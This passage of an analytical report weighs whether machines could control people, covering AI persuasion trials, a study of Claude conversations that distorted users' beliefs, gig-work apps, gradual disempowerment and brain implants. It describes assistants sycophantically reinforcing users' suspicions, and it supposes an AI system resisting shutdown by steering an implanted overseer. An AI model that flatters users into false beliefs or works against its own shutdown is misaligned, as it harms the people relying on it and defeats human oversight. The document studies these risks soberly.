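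A hypernudge should work better than a nudge if personal data make influence stronger, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two results. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In a large set of experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), personalisation made only a small difference, and the number of facts the AI supplied mattered most. Neither result shows how much software could influence someone by adjusting their options every day for ten years.

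In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger reverse the Turing test to examine whether an environment has made people behave like machines. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner could not distinguish its written answers from a person's. Frischmann and Selinger ask whether an observer could distinguish a person's responses in a particular setting from those of a simple machine. One of their main examples is the online contract. People who want to use a website click "I agree" within a second or two, whatever the terms say, and a very short program could do the same.

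Someone who always clicks will agree to whatever terms the company writes, so the company can choose what she agrees to. That is control in Dennett's sense, although only over the click. But the test also picks out harmless behaviour, such as stopping at a red light, which drivers do as predictably as machines but with good reason. A better test would include something unexpected. If the light stays red for ten minutes, most drivers work out that it is broken and drive through carefully, whereas most people would never notice an outrageous clause in the terms.

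### Fourteen minutes of argument

Clicking requires almost no thought, so persuasion, which has to change what people think, is a harder test of what machines can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many more points, on average, each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did.

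| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though the researchers gave them several advantages. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

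The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which left a reader about 23 seconds for each, including the time spent writing replies. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at sensing when a persuader's claims were false. Facts engage a person's judgement, but a reader who can't check 37 claims in one conversation has to take most of them on trust, and a persuader could exploit that.

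In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first exchanged messages with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity, and others with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. A charity that held 10,000 such conversations would therefore collect about £1,470 more with the AI than with the canvassers, but it could not predict how much any particular person would give.

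These effects are averages across many people. Among those who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. That is a remarkable result for one short conversation, but slightly more than half of the opponents still did not support the proposal. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first. Nobody yet knows whether an assistant that someone talks to every day could sustain the effect.

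The experiments also tested only one direction, since every persuader argued for the proposal. To test for control, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI that argued for it or one that argued against it. Suppose 70 per cent supported the proposal after hearing the case for it and 45 per cent after hearing the case against. If nobody would have supported it only after hearing the case against, then 45 per cent would have supported it either way and 30 per cent in neither case. For the remaining 25 per cent, the choice would have depended on which AI they heard. Control would require figures close to 100 and 0 per cent.

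An influence of 25 points would still decide most elections if one side had it and the other didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides could use the best AI, its makers could favour one side by choosing which positions it would argue for. But a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to an AI for 14 minutes, and the people in the experiments were paid to take part.

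### Asking what to do

People don't need to be paid to consult an assistant about their own lives, and they have often decided to trust it before the conversation begins. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they used Claude models to classify the conversations. More than 95 per cent of the classifications they checked were within one severity level of human ones, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

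They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her value judgements or actions don't reflect her own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into thinking that economic needs outweigh everything else. It could also write a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is busy. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars may still go where she wants.

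A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was less common, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

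They also found signs that the harm had happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about one in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always return to the same conversation to say so.

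The false beliefs typically grew through feedback. The user described a suspicion, the assistant agreed enthusiastically, and the user came back with a bigger suspicion. This loop can do terrible damage, but nothing in it steers the person toward a particular outcome.

The scripted messages are closer to direction. Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent the answer word for word and returned for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 exchanges. A smaller number addressed the assistant as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The assistant determined some of what these people did. The study can't show whether they would have obeyed the opposite instruction, since a man who wants to leave his wife, for example, may keep asking until the assistant tells him to. But someone in the habit of following scripts would be easy for the assistant's owner to steer. Erler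 and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards whatever suited the company or its business partners.

Users rarely resisted the assistant, though they objected somewhat more often to its instructions than to its moral verdicts. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than the average, but those in which people regretted their actions received a lower share. People therefore object when they notice a bad result, but many never notice one, so a company that trained its assistant only to please them might make the problem worse. In the rated sample, disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, and the change may partly reflect who chose to leave ratings.

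### Instructions at work

Workers who ignore an app's instructions may lose their income, while a chatbot's users can ignore its advice without losing anything. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) defines algorithmic management as the use of automated tracking and data analysis to do what human managers used to do. The software in *Manna* does much the same through a headset.

Researchers can measure drivers' obedience by comparing the planned delivery route with what the driver did. *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*, published in Supply Chain Management Review, found that three out of four deliveries in a year of data from a large soft drinks company did not follow the planned sequence. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Yu (2025) also found that couriers often departed from the suggested route, but that most stayed close to it.

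The way researchers count departures helps to reconcile these results. A poster from MIT (2018), apparently about the soft drinks project, uses the share of planned legs that the driver did not follow. Suppose a driver is meant to leave the depot, visit shops A, B, C and D in that order, and return. If he visits C before B, only the first and last of the five legs match the plan. By this measure he has departed from 60 per cent of the route, though he may have driven hardly any further and finished at the same time.

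Drivers may have good reasons to change a route, such as knowing that the street outside a school is jammed at half past eight, but they can also be wrong. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where letting staff override the software's forecasts made results worse on average. It also proposes that designers should expect people to follow only some recommendations and choose the recommendations accordingly. This is sensible engineering, but it also makes it harder for people to change the outcome by ignoring a recommendation.

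The soft drinks crews received a plan but no further instructions during the day, so the company could not correct a driver who changed the order. A ride-hailing app keeps sending instructions and records the response to each one. Drivers interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) tried to keep their acceptance rates high because they feared the company would otherwise offer them worse jobs. Some used a setting that accepted every job automatically, so a program was answering for them.

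While that setting is on, a driver will almost certainly set out for whichever passenger the company selects. This is the clearest case in this evidence of a machine directing an individual, and it meets Dennett's definition for a small set of actions. The company is the controller. The driver can switch the setting off or go home, but he may not be able to afford to. In *Beyond Riding* (2025), a driver explains that colleagues who depend on the app for their living don't dare to ignore its warnings. Another describes drivers who skip toilet breaks to avoid missing a bonus. A few interviews can't show how common this is, but the mechanism is ordinary economic pressure, which works without sophisticated psychological techniques.

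Couriers do resist, by finding workarounds that keep their scores up, which researchers call "algorithmic play". *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, a 2025 study, surveyed 435 people in Europe who did small jobs online. Those who felt more closely watched trusted the system less and thought it less fair, and these views affected whether they intended to comply, alter the surveillance or resist it. The survey measured intentions, and people who need the money don't always do what they intend.

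Workers' resistance may also help the company. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers of delivery platforms and asked whether workers who resist the system accidentally strengthen it. The companies notice some of the workers' tricks, decide what they mean and respond. For example, couriers might discover that switching a phone off and on brings better orders. If the company then closes that loophole, the couriers have in effect tested its software.

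### Losing influence when nobody is steering

All the influence described so far has a limited scope, such as an opinion about a policy or the next passenger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over nearly everything without any AI system trying to take it from them. (Two of them also worked on the study of Claude's users.) Their argument has six steps:

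1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose both kinds of influence.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
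5. A loss of influence in one system will spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to survive.

The second step is the most original. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if it doesn't care about them. If it got 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a long general strike would ruin it. It could wait for the strikers to give up if those taxes supplied only 5 per cent and the profits of AI companies supplied the rest. Citizens might still have the vote, but they would have lost one way to make the government respect it.

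In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions and produce most of the culture. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, dependent on systems they neither understand nor influence.

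The comparison with cattle implies more control than the argument supports. A farmer decides where cattle go, but in most of this scenario companies adopt AI because their competitors have, as in Butler's account of engines, and nobody needs to gain control of the people who lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention one possibility that would be closer to a farmer's control, in which AI-made media become so good at exploiting human weaknesses that they reliably override people's judgement. Nothing in the persuasion experiments came close to that.

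Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback loops that make things worse, while real societies also have loops that counteract the harm. When machines threaten people's livelihoods, some of those people organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that countries would respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so people would be unlikely to lose their influence in the same way everywhere.

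Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. But they say little about strikes, riots or new political parties, so Jedlička's complaint is fair. However, the historical examples show that people resist, not that they succeed, and Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance also depends on leverage, which people will lose according to the third step. Screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts, and they would have much less leverage if studios no longer needed writers. Organised opposition therefore has its best chance while employers and governments still depend on people, but at that stage many people may not yet see a reason to object.

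Jedlička doesn't expect everyone to object even then. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry may join its owners in defending it against those who have lost work or independence because of it.

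## Is machine control of people a plausible long-run outcome?

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose their influence just because companies compete with one another. Control through implants would take more. Five conditions would have to hold at the same time:

1. **Access.** Devices can change the brain activity behind a person's decisions, and not only their movements or mood.
2. **A model of the individual.** The controller can work out what a given change will do to this person today.
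3. **Adoption.** Large numbers of people have such devices, or at least the people the controller cares about do.
4. **Motive.** Someone, or some AI system, wants particular behaviour from people and would use implants to get it.
5. **Failed safeguards.** Current limits, off switches, logs and laws don't prevent it.

### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 30 per cent chance of coming true this century. If they are independent, the chance that all five come true is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent (roughly 1 in 400).

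The five conditions are probably not independent, since learning that one holds would probably change how likely the others are. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a future in which AI systems do most brain research and work for a few very powerful owners. Each condition has a 90 per cent chance in that future and a 15 per cent chance in any other. The overall chance of each condition is still 30 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), but the chance of all five is about 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵), almost fifty times what it would be if they were independent.

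One cause could bring about several conditions. A government that wanted obedience could order people to have implants and leave out the safeguards, as in Rafferty's argument about permanent dictatorship. AI that sped up brain research would improve both access and the model of the individual. But the conditions can also work against one another. For example, the first proven case of a company steering a patient would frighten buyers and bring in regulators.

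A long list of conditions can also mislead, because anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate chance. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Asking how close each condition is to being true is more informative.

### Who has an implant?

Only hundreds of people have received a brain-computer interface (BCI), according to NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy*, which treats deep brain stimulation (DBS) as a separate and less sophisticated technology. In November 2026, about 120 people in China had had a BCI for more than a month, according to a Chinese trade site (科技区角, *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人*, 2026). Neuralink reported more than 30 participants the same month, when US regulators allowed it to begin a larger trial in people with motor neurone disease (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal'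 brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Its implant is still investigational (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

In March 2026, China's regulator cleared an implant called NEO for clinical use. Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes it as the first invasive brain-computer interface (BCI) system to be cleared for such use. NEO reads brain signals and operates an air-powered glove that lets people with spinal injuries grasp things. By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it.

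| Device | People who have received it | Electrodes or contacts | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuralink's N1 | More than 30 | 1,024 | Records |
| Beinao-1 (China) | More than 40 | 128 | Records |
| Synchron's Stentrode, first version | 10 | 16 | Records |
| Responsive stimulator for epilepsy | Several thousand | 8 | Records and stimulates |
| DBS | About 208,000 by one 2021 estimate | Usually 8 to 16 | Stimulates; some newer models also record |

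The devices in the table with more than a hundred electrodes only record, while those that stimulate have few electrodes and many more users. A few research volunteers have larger stimulating arrays, which can produce sensations of touch or spots of light. No device has both hundreds of stimulating electrodes and many users.

Neuralink's Blindsight implant would stimulate the brain, turning pictures from a camera into pulses to the visual cortex. The company says the implant is ready, but no patient has received it, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. The best result so far comes from a monkey that looked towards an artificial visual stimulus in at least two-thirds of trials. The neuroscientist Ione Fine, quoted in Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos*, thinks the device could help blind people but is unlikely to produce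 anything like natural sight. Someone who saw dots because of an implant would still decide how to respond to them.

Progress has also been slower than its promoters expected. In July 2024, Elon Musk forecast that a thousand people would have Neuralink implants by 2026. By then, some of the threads in the first patient's brain had slipped out of place, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control of a cursor. Synchron stopped recruiting for trials of its second version because of a faulty cable between the implant and its electronics, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). That version has fewer electrodes than the first because the company gave some up to replace an external wire with a wireless link, which is better for patients.

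### Twenty-six doublings

Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. To match the number of neurons, engineers would have to double the number of channels about 26.4 times, or log₂(86 billion ÷ 1,000).

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record simultaneously had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that Stevenson has since revised this to six years. Using recordings since 1990, the paper estimates a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, where a microscope detects active neurons by their glow. The table starts from 2026.

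| Doubling time | Basis | Years needed | Year reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 195 | 2221 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's revision | 158 | 2184 |
| 5.2 years | Electrode recordings since 1990 | 137 | 2163 |
| 2 years | An assumption, roughly the historical pace of computer chips | 53 | 2079 |
| 1.6 years | Imaging since 1990 | 42 | 2068 |

The fastest of these trends, imaging, is the least relevant to implants because most of it uses animals whose neurons scientists have altered to glow, and light doesn't travel far through a brain. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) says that imaging more neurons means losing some speed, clarity or depth. It suggests that scientists might record every neuron in a mouse's brain between two decades and a century after its publication. A human brain has more than a thousand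 times as many neurons.

Even the electrode trend is hard to interpret. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied, so the points on the graph aren't strictly comparable. They also come mostly from animal experiments, where scientists can use bulky equipment for short sessions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the best electrode recordings at several thousand neurons and says that no method has captured every electrical spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any organism, however small.

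Growth could also stop, so extending the trend for two centuries mostly shows how far away the endpoint is. Giving every neuron its own electrode would take as many electrodes as 84 million of Neuralink's present implants contain. Electrodes displace tissue and their electronics give off heat, and *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) treats the amount of disturbance brain tissue can tolerate as a basic limit on any recording method. AI might help engineers find better methods, but space inside the skull would still be limited.

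### Fewer neurons might be enough

The calculation is about recording, but a controller also needs to stimulate neurons. A recording electrode can often separate the signals of several neighbouring neurons by the shapes of their spikes. When the same electrode delivers a current, it affects a whole patch of cells and the fibres passing through it, with no comparable way to single out one neuron. Scientists can use light to activate single neurons in animals, but they first have to alter the neurons genetically. Stimulation might therefore lag far behind as recording improves.

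But a controller may need far fewer than 86 billion neurons. Talwar and Chapin guided rats with electrodes in only three places. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues trained mice to lick when they saw a certain striped pattern. They could then make the mice lick without seeing the pattern by using light to activate neurons that had responded to it. Activating two well-chosen neurons was sometimes enough to set off the rest of the group. In both the rat and mouse experiments, the scientists triggered behaviour the animals had already learned.

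A similar argument starts from how little information human choices contain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) draws on a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated that people doing tasks such as typing make choices at only about 10 bits a second. A person solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times a second, and practised finger movements carry out each turn. At 10 bits a second, 16 waking hours of choices come to 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. If a controller could insert choices like these and leave the brain to carry them out, it would need to send very little data.

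Nobody knows where or how to insert skills into a person's brain. Jiang argues that adding stimulating channels doesn't proportionally increase how much a person can take in. A pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and past practice before it could produce music. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write in facts or abstract ideas, which would matter more to a controller than piano playing.

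Jiang points out that a BCI recording brain activity may detect a word or action that its user is only considering, so the user has to confirm it before it counts as something they meant. Needing confirmation limits how much more people could communicate through a faster device. A controller wouldn't have to wait for it, and might find the unconfirmed thoughts more useful.

### What inputs can reach

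Control theory offers a precise way to ask whether a few inputs can steer a large system. Let *x*(*t*) be a list of numbers that describes the system at time *t*, such as the activity of each brain region. Let *u*(*t*) be the inputs, such as the current through each electrode. The simplest model is

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the regions affect one another from one step to the next, and *B* describes which regions the inputs reach directly. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.

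Suppose a brain has two regions, with an electrode only in the first:

*x*₁(*t*+1) = 0.5*x*₁(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

*x*₂(*t*+1) = 0.4*x*₁(*t*) + 0.5*x*₂(*t*)

Each region keeps half its activity at each step, and region 1 also passes 0.4 times its activity to region 2. Both start at 0, and the target is 0 for region 1 and 1 for region 2. An input of 2.5 raises region 1 to 2.5. At the next step, region 2 receives 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and an input of −1.25 cancels the 1.25 left in region 1. The controller has set both regions with one electrode, and could reach any other pair of values in the same way.

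The controller can't keep them there, however. Controllability only guarantees that a system can pass through a state. In this example, region 2 falls to 0.5 one step later because region 1 is no longer driving it. To hold region 2 at 1, the controller would have to hold region 1 at 1.25, whatever side effects that caused.

Controllability also allows inputs of any size. If the connection between the regions is 0.01 instead of 0.4, the system is still controllable, but the first input now has to be 100. If any input above 3 damages the brain, the controller can never safely raise region 1 above 6 or region 2 above 0.12.

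Shi Gu, Danielle Bassett and colleagues applied this kind of model to real brains in *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015). They used scans of eight people to estimate the connections between 234 brain regions, and calculated how an input to one region could affect the rest. In principle, an input to any single region could control the whole network, but they regarded this as extremely hard in practice because of the energy it would take. Their measure of how easily an input could reach the most difficult states, which gets smaller as the energy needed increases, averaged about 2.5 × 10⁻²³. They also reported that regions active when people are at rest were suited to moving the brain into nearby states, while regions involved in self-control were suited to moving it into more distant ones.

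Chengyi Tu and colleagues challenged both findings in *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability* (2018). They applied the same methods to four datasets and found that controlling the network always took more than one region. Patterns that Gu's team had linked to the brain's wiring also appeared in randomised networks. Tu and colleagues concluded that doctors should not use these calculations to choose where to stimulate. Gu, Bassett and Fabio Pasqualetti defended their approach the following year.

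For a would-be controller, the disagreement about one region matters less than the number of places a device can safely stimulate. Even if the network passes a mathematical test, the input required is no use if it would kill the patient. Clinicians generally keep DBS below 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre in each pulse to avoid damaging tissue, and strong stimulation of the cortex can cause seizures. More electrodes would help, because a second electrode in region 2 could raise that region to 1 directly, with an input of only 1.

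The model is also very simple. It assumes that effects add up linearly, which isn't true of real neurons, and the scans show where bundles of fibres run but not which way the signals travel. Even a perfect version would only show how to reach a particular pattern of brain activity. A controller would still need to know which pattern makes Ines stay in her job.

### Knowing one person

To find that pattern, a controller would need a model of Ines in particular. Trial and error works while a device is simple. A device with eight contacts used one at a time, ten levels of current and five frequencies has 400 settings, which software could try in about 13 months at one a day. A device with 1,000 electrodes, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹. A controller could try only a tiny fraction of them, so it would have to predict the effects of patterns it had never used. Better access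 therefore makes the second condition harder to meet.

A controller could learn from other people's devices first, as the company in the earlier example learned from 100,000 customers. That works better for what people have in common, such as the location of the cortex that moves the hand, than for what Ines thinks of her employer, which depends on her own history. Her brain would also change as she learned, so a model that was accurate in March might be wrong by June.

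A controller with a complete computer emulation of Ines's brain could test each pattern on the copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says such an emulation would require advances in recording brain activity, mapping the connections between neurons and simulating the result. All three have improved greatly since 2008, but significant obstacles remain. Someone with an emulation of Ines could also use it to find out which arguments would persuade her, without touching her brain.

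### Would people accept the implants?

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Thirteen per cent thought their widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. Twenty per cent said they would want a chip themselves, and 78 per cent said they would not. In a 2016 survey with somewhat different wording, 32 per cent had wanted one. People were much keener on medical uses, and 77 per cent favoured chips that would help paralysed people move.

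These answers were about a product that didn't exist, so they are weak evidence of what people would do if their colleagues had one. If Bostrom's argument from competition is right, many people might accept an implant they disliked in order to keep their jobs. Even if only 20 per cent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States had an implant, that would be 52 million people.

Pew also found that 59 per cent of people would find the chips more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. Companies that want to sell implants therefore have a reason to include an off switch, which makes it less likely that people will adopt implants whose safeguards fail. That incentive is weaker once people have had the operation.

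Neuralink reportedly aims for mass adoption by 2031. Its number of participants rose from 12 in September 2025 to more than 30 in November 2026. If it doubled every year from 30, it would reach a billion after about 25 years. This projection is unreliable, because the participants are paralysed volunteers in trials, and a small trial can double by admitting a few dozen people. But adoption doesn't face the same physical limits as channel counts. It is more likely that very many people will have rather crude implants than that anybody will have an implant that reaches every neuron.

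### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Someone who wanted to control behaviour would still need a reason to use implants. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A controller usually wants people's behaviour for the sake of something else, such as money, work or votes.
2. It can often get the same thing by persuading people, paying them or replacing them with machines.
3. These methods need no surgery, work on people who refuse implants and are easier to adjust.
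4. A capable controller, including a capable AI system, would therefore choose them.

Suppose Ines's employer could get her to stay by paying her an extra £3,000 a year. If an implant that made her stay cost £30,000 to fit, it would take ten years to pay for itself, even if it worked perfectly. The employer could also buy software to do her bookkeeping, and would then no longer need her to stay. Replacing workers becomes cheaper as AI improves, so the AI that could run such an implant would also reduce the need for it.

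This is a strong argument against anyone fitting implants in order to control people, but it applies little to implants that people already have. If Ines has one for depression, her employer needs only access to the settings and doesn't have to pay for the surgery. The employer would then weigh £3,000 a year against the cost of a break-in or a deal with the manufacturer. People might adopt implants to treat illness, play games or keep up with colleagues, and the devices would then be available to a controller who would never have paid for them.

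Even so, the implant would have to work, and today's stimulation can change someone's mood with unpredictable results, whereas persuasion and pay can be aimed at one decision. Ines's employer would do better to pay her £3,000, which would probably make her stay, than to use a free method that might make her resign. The employer might also face a criminal charge if someone examined her device's log. Free access becomes tempting only after the first two conditions are met.

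A controller might care a great deal about a few people who can't be bought or persuaded. Suppose 20 people have the authority to shut down an AI system that acts to keep itself running. If one adult in a hundred has a suitable implant, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 does (1 − 0.99²⁰). Steering that person could keep the system running if all 20 have to agree to a shutdown, but would achieve nothing if any one of them can order it. An organisation could therefore reduce this danger by changing its voting rule, without regulating implants.

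The sceptic's first premise is also sometimes false. A controller's ultimate goal may be for people to behave or feel a certain way, and replacing the people wouldn't achieve that. Williamson's humanoids, for example, have to keep Underhill safe, which they can't do by replacing him with a machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives the example of an AI system that is told to make people happy and does so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. This may well take fewer resources than making them happy through good jobs and friendships. The system would control how people felt, and would need to control what they did only if they tried to have the electrodes removed.

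One argument against machine control of people is that those who might want it have easier ways to get what they want. This argument is strong for employers and advertisers, who want something from people. It is weaker for rulers who want loyalty itself, or for software with badly chosen goals about human welfare.

### Comparing implants with dependence

Payment, replacement and persuasion all belong to the other route, in which people come to depend on machines that never enter their bodies. Experts forecasting human agency were mostly thinking of this route. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Pew and Elon University asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers would make AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

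The 56 per cent were not predicting that machines would control people, since someone could lose easy control of a mortgage application because a bank's software was badly designed. The experts also chose whether to answer, so the percentages don't represent experts in general. In early 2025, Elon University asked a similar group about 2035 again. Of the 301 who replied, more expected people's sense of agency to change for the worse than for the better, though this is a forecast of how much control people will feel they have rather than how much they will have.

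The two routes are at very different stages:

| Condition | Through implants | Through dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Few contacts in devices that stimulate; no way to select a decision | Screens, wages and services that people already use |
| Model of the individual | Days of recordings for one person's mood; none for complex decisions | Messages, searches and records of past behaviour |
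| Adoption | Hundreds with BCIs, and perhaps a few hundred thousand with DBS | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week |
| Motive | Weak while cheaper means work | Sales, labour and political support |
| Failed safeguards | Device rules and current limits exist; no known attack on a patient's DBS | Patchy laws; people can often leave, but at a cost |

Each condition is closer to being met in the right-hand column, but dependence gives a controller reliable power over only some decisions and a weaker influence over many others. The drivers who accepted every job still chose what to think about the company, and most people can ignore a chatbot. An implant that could select its user's decisions would be far worse, but no one has shown how to build one, and the electrode trends give no reason to expect it this century. AI could speed up the research, so it makes sense to keep checking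 how many places a device can stimulate and which specific effects it can produce.

Dependence could also lead people to accept implants. Someone who can't do her job without an assistant has a good reason to get a device that connects her to it faster, and she would probably find the merger argument more persuasive than most people do now. But by then the assistant's owner would have less need of the device to control her, because he could already threaten to switch the assistant off.
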